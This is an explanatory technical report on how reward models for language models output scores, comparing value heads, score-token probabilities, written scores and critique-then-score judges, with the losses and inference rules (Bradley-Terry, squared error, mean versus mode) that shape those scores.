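# How language-model reward models output a score: value heads, token probabilities and written judgements

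## What does a reward model output, and in what forms?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a rating of the response. The response usually comes from a large language model, and the reward model is usually a language model too, adapted to judge text rather than answer questions. Developers build reward models because most requests have no known correct answer to check against. A program can run unit tests on code or compare a sum with the known result, but it cannot check whether a condolence letter has the right tone. So developers train a model on judgements, mostly from people and sometimes from other AI systems, and use its ratings where asking a person would be too slow or expensive.

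*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups the three main uses of the ratings by the stage at which they are used. When a finished language model answers a question, it can produce several candidate answers, and the reward model picks the best (best-of-N). When developers assemble training data from a model's own output, the reward model filters out weak examples. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) generates responses, the reward model rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. Most reward models rate a whole response, but a process reward model rates each step of a longer solution, such as a mathematical proof.

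### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into two parts. The large part, the backbone, turns the tokens so far into a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. The small part, the output layer, is a matrix that converts the hidden state into one raw number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

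A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If the logit for the token "4" is 0.81 higher than the logit for "3", "4" is about 2.2 times as probable, because *e* to the power 0.81 is about 2.2.

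The model writes by selecting one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the computation for the next position. The text doesn't include the probabilities of the other tokens, so a reader who sees "4" can't tell whether "3" was almost as likely or very unlikely. A developer can take a rating from the hidden state, the probabilities or the finished text.

### Labels and ways of judging

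The judgements that reward models learn from come in two main kinds. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a mark on the better one. A numeric rating attaches a number to a single response, often on a scale from 1 to 5. (In mathematics the number may simply be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.)

Subtracting one response's rating from another's gives a preference, but it can miss differences that annotators see when they compare the responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds of label. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales and then chose between the two, from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option to call a tie. The correlation between the preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal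 helpfulness ratings. In early experiments, preferences derived from ratings also made comparatively poor training data for preference-based models.

Ratings, though, can distinguish a pair of terrible answers from a pair of excellent ones, even when both pairs have the same preference label. The type of label also affects how developers train the model. With preference pairs, they typically use the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. With numeric ratings, they can penalise the distance between the model's number and the annotator's.

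Trained reward models also differ in how many responses they judge at once. In pointwise judging, the model rates one response alone, while in pairwise judging it compares two responses in the same prompt. A reward model trained on preference pairs can still rate responses one at a time, because the pairing is used only to compute the loss.

Pairwise judging makes fine differences easier to notice, but it has drawbacks. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested language-model judges with distractors, which are superficial features that judges favour even though they don't improve the response. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, reaching 120 for sixteen responses.

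Some systems combine the two. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an NVIDIA language model, describes a reward model that reads two responses together and gives each its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Comparing every pair of the sixteen responses to a prompt would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges them in a ring and compares each only with its neighbours. Each response appears in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second, and its basic reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. The ranking score is used only to break ties between helpfulness scores, which is a practical way to handle the "better 3" problem in the annotators' data. If both responses get a 4 and the ranking score is 3, slightly favouring the first, the tiebreak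 formula changes their scores to 4.5 and 3.5.

### One response in four formats

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and a language model responds, "Ten minutes, then put it straight into cold water." The table shows how a reward model might rate this response in each of the four main formats. The numbers are invented.

| Format | Where the rating comes from | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
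| Value head | An added layer on the hidden state | 1.37 |
| Score-token probabilities | The probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" | 3.75 |
| Written score | The token that the model writes | 4 |
| Critique, then score | The token that the model writes after a critique | 4 |

A **value head** is a small layer that the developer adds to map the model's hidden state to a single number. Typically it takes the hidden state at the last token, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the egg answer the sum is 1.37, and the model writes no text. If the head learned from preference pairs, 1.37 is informative only in comparison with other scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The egg answer ranks above a rival that scores 0.90 and below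 one that scores 2.10. A head trained on numeric ratings instead returns a score on the annotators' scale. It may also have several outputs. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained for *HelpSteer2-Preference* returns five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

**Score-token probabilities.** The developer can also keep the language model's architecture unchanged and prompt it to rate the response from 1 to 5. At the position where the score belongs, the model assigns a probability to each score token, a single token that stands for a rating. The expected score is the average of the five ratings, weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.01 for "1", 0.05 for "2", 0.25 for "3", 0.56 for "4" and 0.13 for "5", the expected score is 3.75. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*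 (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bases a reward model for proof steps on this calculation.

The tokens needn't be digits. One common variant is to ask the model whether the response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pairwise variant as a baseline. The prompt shows the response beside a reference response, and the reward is the probability of the token that marks the response as better than the reference.

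**Written score.** With the same prompt and probabilities, the model can instead write its answer. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes "4". A program then has to find the number in the text, which is usually easy but can fail. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, the scoring program looks for an integer from 1 to 10, forces it into that range if necessary, and assigns a default score of 5 after three failed attempts. Scales also vary. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requests a single integer from 0 to 100 and no explanation.

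**Critique, then score.** Finally, the model may write out its reasoning before it gives a score. For the egg, it might write that ten minutes is about right and that cold water stops the cooking, but that the answer never mentions whether the water should already be boiling. Then it writes "4". The model conditions on this critique when it produces the score, so the critique changes the hidden state at the score position and therefore the logits. The rating is the same here as it was without a critique, but it could have dropped to 2 if the model had noted a serious error. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) calls judges that reason first "Thinking" and judges that output only a verdict "Answer-Only". Its judges compare two stories and output "A" or "B", so the distinction also applies to pairwise judging.

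Large developers use this last format. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* works through the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before scoring them. Nearly a year later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a successor with a penalty on the length of its reasoning, which reduces the compute needed to run it. The successor compares every response with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it, and averages scores on separate criteria instead of using one overall score.

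The four formats overlap because they mix two choices: where the number comes from, and whether the model writes a critique first. Ji and colleagues' model writes a critique and an integer, but its reward is the expected score at the position of that integer. In their example, the model writes a 4 and the reward is 3.842. Other models write a critique and then apply a value head. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classes these hybrids as "semi-scalar" reward models.

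Terminology is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues call the value-head design "discriminative", Wu calls it "scalar", and Razin and colleagues call it "explicit". Here, a generative reward model is one that keeps its language-modelling output and judges by producing tokens, with or without a critique. This definition covers the other three rows of the table, including the second, where the developer reads the probabilities and may ignore the token itself.

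"Value head" is a worse term because it has two established meanings. Wu uses it for the layer that outputs the reward, as this report does. In reinforcement learning it more often belongs to the critic, a separate model that helps to train the policy. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes the critic's value head as estimating, at every token, the reward still to come. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, also places a "value head" beside the language-model output and calls the layer that produces the reward a "score head". The two heads can look identical in code, since each is a small layer with one output, but the reward model's head rates the finished egg answer, while the critic's head predicts, after the words "Ten minutes", how well the rest is likely to score.

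A language model can also serve as an implicit reward model, without an added layer or a judging prompt. The reward is the log-probability it assigns to a response, relative to a reference model's.

### Order and size

How much the format matters depends partly on how the score is used. To pick the best of several answers, a developer needs only their order, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 2 and 9.

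Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between rewards. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training pushes each response's probability up or down. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while rewards of 1, 2 and 9 give about −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. The ranking is the same, but the middle response's advantage falls from zero to negative, so training discourages it. This is why Wang and colleagues, in *RRC*, want a reward in reinforcement learning to preserve the order of the responses and to differ between them in proportion to their real differences in quality.

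GRPO's subtraction and division remove the overall level and unit of the scores. In regression, both matter because the aim is to predict an annotator's rating. If the annotator gave the egg answer 3.8, then 3.75 is an excellent prediction and 1.37 a terrible one, even if the value head that produced the 1.37 ranks every response correctly. Filtering can also depend on the level, because a rule such as "keep everything above 4" works only if a 4 means roughly the same thing from one prompt to the next. Ji and colleagues therefore report three measures. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, Pearson correlation is unaffected by a different unit or starting point, and mean squared error is low only when the scores are close to the actual ratings.

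## How does a value head produce a score?

A value head replaces a language model's output layer, a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Razin and colleagues call this the unembedding matrix. To build a reward model, developers remove the matrix or ignore it, and put a single row of weights in its place. The reward r then comes from the hidden state h by the formula

r = u·h + b

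Here u is that row of weights, u·h is the weighted sum of the entries of h, and b is a learned constant. Suppose the hidden state for the egg answer had only three entries, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.61 and a constant of 0.10. The reward would be 0.45 − 0.40 + 1.22 + 0.10 = 1.37. In a real model with eight billion parameters, h typically has 4,096 entries, so the head adds only 4,097 parameters.

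This design has hardly changed in six years. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) started from a model that could already write summaries and added a linear head with random weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, removed the unembedding layer and had the model output one number. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for cultural propriety, uses the same formula and also starts the head with random weights. Training usually updates the backbone along with the head, as it does in *CRISP*, so the hidden states also change until good and bad responses differ in the direction that u measures.

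### The last token and the second layer

These language models use a causal mask, so the hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The hidden state after "Ten minutes" contains nothing about the cold water. Only the last position depends on the whole response, so developers usually read the reward there, often at a special end-of-sequence token. When they process several responses together, they pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens, so the code has to find the last real token in each response.

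Other positions can work almost as well as the last token. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, compared several options on a reward model for text, images and video. Using the last token gave an average accuracy of 64.8% across six benchmarks, and averaging the hidden states over the response gave 64.6%. Combinations of the first and last tokens did slightly worse, at 62.7% to 63.4%.

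They also tested a two-layer head. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a shorter vector (1,024 entries instead of 2,560), applies a non-linear function to each entry, and takes a weighted sum. The non-linear step lets one feature change the effect of another. For example, a two-layer head can reward brevity in correct answers without rewarding it in incorrect ones, whereas a linear head that rewards brevity adds the same amount for it in both.

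The best two-layer head scored only slightly higher than a linear one, at 64.8% against 64.0%. The choice of non-linear function mattered more than the extra layer. Of the two-layer heads that used other functions, one tied with the linear head and three did worse, the lowest scoring 60.5%. The extra layer probably helps so little because the backbone already has dozens of non-linear layers, which training can adjust to compute something like "short and correct" before the head produces a score.

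### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most heads learn from preference pairs, which requires turning two rewards into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each item a positive strength p. The probability that item 1 beats item 2 is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), so an item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times out of four.

A value head can output negative numbers, which can't be strengths. The solution is to set p = exp(r), meaning *e* to the power r, which is always positive. As Lambert shows, the probability then simplifies when the top and bottom of the fraction are divided by exp(r₁):

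P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product over pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. For one pair, the loss is

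loss = −log σ(reward of chosen response − reward of rejected response)

The egg answer scores 1.37. If a rival scores 0.90, the gap is 0.47, and σ(0.47) is about 0.62, so the model gives the egg answer a 62% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.49 if the annotator preferred the egg answer. If the annotator preferred the rival, the gap becomes −0.47 and the loss rises to 0.96. The correction is also larger in the second case, because the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability the model gave the annotator's choice, which is 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

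Adding 100 to both rewards changes them to 101.37 and 100.90, but the gap is still 0.47, so the probability, the loss and the correction stay the same. The constant b cancels for the same reason, so this loss can't train it. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the model could also add a different constant for every prompt without penalty. So if the egg answer scores 1.37 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 0.90, the egg answer isn't necessarily better.

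Developers who want a zero point have to choose one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI shifted the rewards after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. For InstructGPT, it did the same with demonstrations written by its labelers.

The unit is less arbitrary, because a gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Doubling every reward would raise the 62% to 72% and change the loss. But if annotators always agree on a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the rewards can spread very far apart.

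The plain loss also treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.) tried two ways of using the strength of the preference, coded from 1 to 3. One subtracts the strength from the gap, so a stronger preference needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. The other multiplies the loss by the strength, which has the same effect as showing the model each preference one to three times. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, the models trained with the plain loss and with subtraction both scored 91.5%, and the model trained with multiplication scored 92.7%. NVIDIA kept the multiplied version for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

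### Training on ratings

With numeric ratings, the head can learn from one response at a time. The usual loss is the squared error. If an annotator rated the egg answer 3.8 and the head outputs 1.37, the loss is 2.43 squared, or about 5.9. Adding 100 to every reward would now make the loss much larger, and b is now useful because it shifts the rewards onto the annotators' scale.

Most datasets can't show which loss produces the better ranking, because they contain only ratings or only preferences. Wang and colleagues had both for the same responses, and trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each. The model trained with squared error on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, which was 1.5 points above the plain Bradley–Terry loss and 0.3 points above the version that uses preference strength. Training on the ratings first and the preferences second reached 93.7%, which suggests that the two kinds of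 label contain different information. These results come from only one dataset and one benchmark, though, and the 0.3-point difference is small.

The squared-error model's scores mostly stayed within the 0 to 4 range of its training labels, where 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful, whereas the best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend squared-error heads for filtering training data by a fixed threshold. A Bradley–Terry head can still pick the best of ten responses to the same prompt.

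### More outputs, more bins, more positions

Adding rows of weights gives a head more outputs. Wang and colleagues' five-output model scored 92.4%, slightly below the model trained on helpfulness alone. Anyone who needs a single reward from it has to decide how to weight the five outputs. ArmoRM, a public reward model, uses a small additional network to weight its 19 outputs for each prompt. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which rates research questions, gives each quality its own small transformer, which takes the hidden states of the last 50 tokens as input. Each of these heads selects a category, and the final score is the sum of the selected categories.

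A head can also use many outputs for one quality, by dividing the scale into bins and predicting a probability for each. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* that a head with a single output often fails to capture uncertainty. A score of 0.5 could mean that a response is mediocre, or that it might be either perfect or worthless, and the probabilities across the bins can distinguish the two cases.

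*Seer* (2026), which guides the searches of AI research agents, uses 201 bins between −1 and 1. Its score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities, which is the same calculation as the expected score but with bins in place of score tokens. In training, *Seer* spreads each target over neighbouring bins in a bell curve, so that small errors are penalised less than large ones.

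That smoothing seems to matter. *Start Classifying* (2026) compared heads for the critic in reinforcement learning by the resulting policy's average accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy was 15.88% with a squared-error critic, 14.86% with a histogram that put each target entirely in one bin, and 18.74% with the smoothed version. A critic has a different job from a reward model, so this is only indirect evidence for reward heads.

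Other designs predict a distribution without fixed bins. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) estimates the distribution's quantiles. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) produces a set of rewards by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, while the underlying language model stays frozen.

The same head can also give a score at every token. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn to predict after each token whether the final answer will be correct. Without such training, the scores before the last token are mostly noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested how well standard Bradley–Terry models choose between two responses given only the first half of each. A model with 4 billion parameters was right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, and one with 32 billion was right 60.1% of the time.

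Nikulkov then added two penalties to the loss. One pulls every intermediate score towards the final score, and the other pulls neighbouring scores together. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to 78.1% for the smaller model and 88.9% for the larger, while accuracy on complete responses barely changed. In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The score falls sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

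These penalties make the reward head very similar to a critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the critic's usual loss as the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns, and Nikulkov's first penalty has the same form. In his reinforcement learning experiments, one model could serve as both reward model and critic, which cut peak memory use by 27% without making the trained policy worse.

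### Several responses in one pass

An ordinary head scores each response without information about the others. Yang and colleagues instead put the prompt and all the candidate responses into one sequence, with a separator token between responses. The backbone processes the sequence once, and the two-layer head reads the hidden state at the last token of each response. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the best response. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

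Because of the causal mask, the second response's score can depend on the first response, but not the other way round. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order during training so that the model doesn't learn to favour a position. A response's score can still change depending on which other responses it is scored with, so it is even less of an absolute rating than an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward.

The benefit of joint scoring depends on the base model. It raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% with Molmo2-4B, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with Qwen3-VL-4B, where separate scoring was more accurate on three of the six benchmarks. With both models, joint scoring was more accurate on the two benchmarks that involve picking the best of four responses, which is the task it was built for.

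Joint scoring is also faster, because the model processes the prompt only once. With four responses about a video, it was up to 3.9 times as fast. With images, where the responses make up more of the text, it was about twice as fast.

Yang and colleagues then trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO, using joint scoring in some runs and separate scoring in others. On WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, the joint reward raised the win rate from 54.6% to 60.2%. The best of four runs with separate scoring reached 55.8%, and another collapsed into repeating exclamation marks. The runs used different learning rates and penalties, so the reward model may not explain the whole gap. The accuracy tests also used at most four responses, fewer than the sixteen per prompt in *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

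### What the head gives up

A value head can output any real number, so it can separate two responses that would both get a 4 on a five-point scale, and exact ties are rare. It needs only one forward pass, which Wang and colleagues estimate takes about as much compute as generating one token, compared with hundreds of tokens for a judge that writes out its justification.

But a developer who uses a value head loses the text interface. The head learns one scale from its labels, and writing a new scale into the prompt won't change what its numbers mean. It also outputs no explanation for its score, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their own model.

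The value head also replaces the pretrained output layer. That layer has rows for tokens such as "4" and "Yes", trained on a vast amount of text, whereas the new row starts from random numbers and is trained only on the reward data. An early exception was the verifier for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Lambert explains that it kept the output layer and computed its score from the logits with only two new parameters.

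### Looking inside a head

A linear head outputs only a number, but it has an advantage over a written judgement for inspection, because everything that affects the reward has to pass through one known list of weights. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) built a software library around this fact. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final hidden state is the sum of these additions. Multiplying each addition by the head's weights therefore splits the reward exactly into one contribution per component.

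Nadaf applied this to ArmoRM and to Skywork-Reward, a public model with a single output. In Skywork-Reward, the score gap between the better and worse responses typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. The last few layers made the largest contributions.

The size of a component's contribution was a poor guide to its causal effect on the score. Nadaf copied one component's activity from the worse response into the model's run on the better one, and measured how far the reward moved. For one pair of responses in Skywork-Reward, the last layer made the biggest contribution, but the first had the biggest effect. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Each average rests on just three pairs, so the exact figures mean little, but neither suggests a strong positive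 correlation. Nadaf attributes this to the fact that other components can compensate for a late layer, while everything downstream depends on the early ones.

The library can also test how concepts affect the score. Nadaf found directions in the hidden state that correspond to qualities such as agreement or confidence, and added them in varying amounts. In Skywork-Reward, adding more agreement raised the reward almost linearly. Confidence and hedging also raised it, by similar amounts, though those two should have opposite effects. The method may therefore be picking up something that all the concepts share, so it may not be a reliable way to detect a head that rewards flattery.

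*SteerRM* (2026) aims to correct biases as well as find them. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The autoencoders were trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B language model and provide 131,072 features per layer. Reward training changes the hidden states, so *SteerRM* also tests how well rebuilding them from those features preserves the reward model's behaviour.

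## Why is the number a model writes not always its best estimate?

Suppose the egg answer deserves a score of 3.8. A value head can output 3.8 as easily as 4, but a language model that writes its score has to express it in tokens. It usually writes the most probable tokens, which may not form the number closest to that score.

### Decimals and integers

The decimal 3.8 takes three tokens, "3", "." and "8". The probability of 3.8 is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. As Ji and colleagues point out, the probability of the "3" is a poor guide to the model's confidence in 3.8. The "3" has the combined probability of every number that starts with 3.

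Two invented cases show how the first digit's probabilities can mislead about how certain the model is of the whole rating. In one, the model is certain of the "3" but spreads the next digit evenly from 0 to 9, so the rating could be anything from 3.0 to 3.9. In the other, the model gives 3.9 and 4.0 a probability of 0.5 each, so the first digit is equally likely to be 3 or 4, even though the two possible ratings differ by only 0.1.

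Choosing the most probable token at each step can also miss the most probable number. Suppose the model gives 4.0 a probability of 0.35, and gives 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 a probability of 0.13 each. The most probable first token is "3", at 0.65, so the model writes one of the five numbers starting with 3, although 4.0 is more than twice as probable as any of them. The average of this distribution is about 3.8, but the five numbers are tied, so the model writes 3.8 only if the tie is broken in its favor.

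Models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Ji and colleagues note that "3.85" may end in a single token "85" or in two tokens, "8" and "5". *Next Token Is Enough* (2025), which uses Qwen2-VL to rate image quality, gives the example of 3.99, where each digit is a separate token.

An integer from 1 to 5 avoids these problems because it needs only one token, but 3.8 then has to be rounded to 4. Ratings of 3.6 and 4.4 also both become 4, although Ji and colleagues say they should lead to different rankings. Rounding can also widen a gap: 3.4 and 3.6 become 3 and 4. If true ratings are spread evenly between the integers, rounding adds only about 0.08 to the average squared error. It does more harm when a developer compares several good responses to one prompt, because their ratings may well differ by less than a point. A scale from 0 to 100 would reduce the rounding, but with many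 tokenisers some scores would again need more than one token.

Rounding affects the training labels too. An annotator's 4 may stand for anything from 3.5 to 4.5, but ordinary training teaches the model to reproduce the 4. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, instead raise the total probability of all the numbers a rounded label could stand for. Calculating this total takes little computation because neighbouring numbers share their leading digits. If the label means "between 440 and 449", the total is the probability of writing "44", and the loss sets no target for the last digit. Their experiments include molecular measurements and the running times of programs, but not ratings of text.

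### What cross-entropy loss leaves out

The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. Suppose the correct rating is "1" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 is on "2" or on "5". But the average of the distribution is 1.4 in the first case and 2.6 in the second, so the second average has sixteen times the squared error.

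When ratings have decimals, the loss can be lower for the model with larger errors. For example, if the correct rating is 4.0, model A might give 4.0 a probability of 0.1 and 3.9 a probability of 0.9, while model B gives 4.0 and 4.9 a probability of 0.5 each. The loss is 2.30 for A and 0.69 for B, but A is never wrong by more than 0.1. If each model samples its rating from its distribution, B's average squared error is 45 times A's.

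Several researchers have tried to make the loss depend on how far a wrong number is from the correct one. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Gaussian Cross Entropy uses the same bell-curve smoothing as *Seer*, but on number tokens instead of bins. Number Token Loss adds a penalty for each wrong number, equal to its probability multiplied by its distance from the correct number. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.4 for the probability on "2" and 1.6 for the probability on "5".

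Both methods work well in principle for a one-token score. Chen and colleagues argue that for longer numbers, penalties on individual tokens still don't account for the size of the whole number. They tested this on 100 tasks in which a small network predicts a number from a row of a table and writes it digit by digit. Number Token Loss barely changed the average error, lowering it from 0.533 to 0.531 in the better of two versions. Reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the squared error of the completed number, reduced it to 0.515.

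Cross-entropy has the advantage that its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the annotators' ratings. If annotators would rate a response 3 in 30% of cases and 4 in 70%, the best probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probabilities should therefore approach the annotators' frequencies. Annotators who hesitate probably do so between neighbouring ratings, so the model can learn from examples which numbers are close, even though the loss does not depend on the distance between ratings. *Next Token Is Enough* describes this pattern in well-trained models, where the digits 2 and 4 also have high probabilities when the correct digit is 3.

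So the ignored distances mainly make learning less efficient. But even a model with perfect probabilities has to turn them into one number.

### Mode, median and mean

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem in decision theory. The model's probabilities describe what the true rating might be, and the evaluation metric sets the penalty for each possible error. The best answer has the lowest expected penalty.

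Their example is the product review "This keybord is suitable for fast typers". The model gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The table shows how well three possible answers would do on average if those probabilities are right.

| Answer | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (mode) | 40% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
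| 3 (median) | 30% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0% | 1.44 | 2.76 |

If only exact matches count, the best answer is the most probable one, or mode. A model that always writes its most probable token gives this answer even if the developer cares about something other than exact matches. Here it writes "5", although it gives a 60% probability to three stars or fewer.

The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising an answer slightly moves it closer to every rating above it and further from every rating below it by the same amount, so the expected error falls if more than half of the probability lies above the answer.

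For squared error, the best answer is the mean. Write y for the true rating, μ for its mean, a for the answer and E for the average over the model's probabilities. Then

E[(y − a)²] = E[(y − μ)²] + 2(μ − a)·E[y − μ] + (μ − a)²

= E[(y − μ)²] + (μ − a)², because E[y − μ] = 0.

The first term is the variance, which doesn't depend on the answer, and the second is zero only when a = μ. In the example the variance is 2.76. Answering "5" adds 1.8 squared, or 3.24, for a total of 6.00.

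Reward models often have to rank responses rather than predict ratings, and the mean can be optimal there as well. Lukasik and colleagues cite a theorem for the case where the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order is the difference between their true ratings. For two responses with ratings y₁ and y₂, ranking the first one lower incurs a penalty of y₁ − y₂ when that is positive, and ranking the second one lower incurs a penalty of y₂ − y₁ when that is positive. On average, the first penalty minus the second is E[y₁] − E[y₂], so putting the response with the higher mean on top gives the smaller expected penalty.

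If every misordering counts equally, ranking responses by their mean scores can give the wrong order. Suppose one response is certain to be a 3, and another has a 60% chance of being a 4 and a 40% chance of being a 1. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.8, but the second is better 60% of the time. This matters for benchmarks that only count how often a reward model picks the better response.

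### Regression-aware inference

Lukasik and colleagues called their method regression-aware inference with LLMs, or RAIL. The model answers the same prompt several times, choosing its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a program takes the mean or median of the answers. The model needs no extra training.

Averaging a handful of answers gives most of the benefit. If the model's probabilities are right, the mean of k independent answers has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/k) times the variance. For the keyboard review, that is 5.52 with one answer and 2.93 with sixteen. Even a single random answer has a lower expected squared error than the most probable answer, which has 6.00.

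The main experiments used three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 and sixteen answers per prompt. In one task, the model rated how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5. In the other, it predicted the star rating of an Amazon review. The table gives the root mean squared error for similarity and the mean absolute error for reviews, so lower is better in both.

| PaLM-2 size | Similarity: greedy answer | Similarity: mean | Reviews: greedy answer | Reviews: median |
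| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest (XXS) | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Medium (S) | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Largest (L) | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

RAIL was better in all six comparisons than the greedy answer, which comes from always taking the most probable token. The improvement was usually 3% to 5%, but only 1% for the largest model on reviews. Lukasik and colleagues report that the benefit shrinks as models grow, and they connect this with entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. On reviews, entropy fell from 1.06 in the smallest model to 0.36 in the largest. When almost all the probability is on one rating, the mode, median and mean are nearly the same.

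The evidence for a shrinking benefit is weaker on sentence similarity, where the entropy fell only from 1.14 to 0.98. The figures in the table also come from a version of RAIL that gives extra weight to the more probable answers. Without that weighting, and with ordinary random sampling, the mean reduced the largest model's error by 7.6%, to 0.580, and the medium model's by 6.4%.

PaLM-2 is several generations old, and tests on newer models have had mixed results. The strongest support for using the mean comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which compared the mean with the mode for four language-model judges, including GPT-4o. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges rated single responses from 1 to 9 without a critique, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%,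 and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

They also tested the mean rounded to the nearest integer, which scored 85.2% with GPT-4o and 75.0% with Llama, both slightly above the median. So less than half of the improvement comes from choosing a better integer. The rest comes from keeping the fraction, partly because integer scores often tie. RewardBench counts only whether the judge picks the better response, which is where the mean can in theory go wrong. But a rule that compares each response's chance of being better scored no higher than the mean, at 87.8% and 78.9%.

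Results on predicting the ratings themselves are less favourable. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) tested RAIL on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six datasets of ratings for sentence similarity, translations and code. With prompting alone, RAIL raised the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.550 to 0.560, and the average error, as a share of each rating scale, rose slightly from 25.1% to 25.5%. RAIL helped more after fine-tuning on the ratings, raising the correlation from 0.572 to 0.618 and reducing the error from 18.9% to 17.9%.

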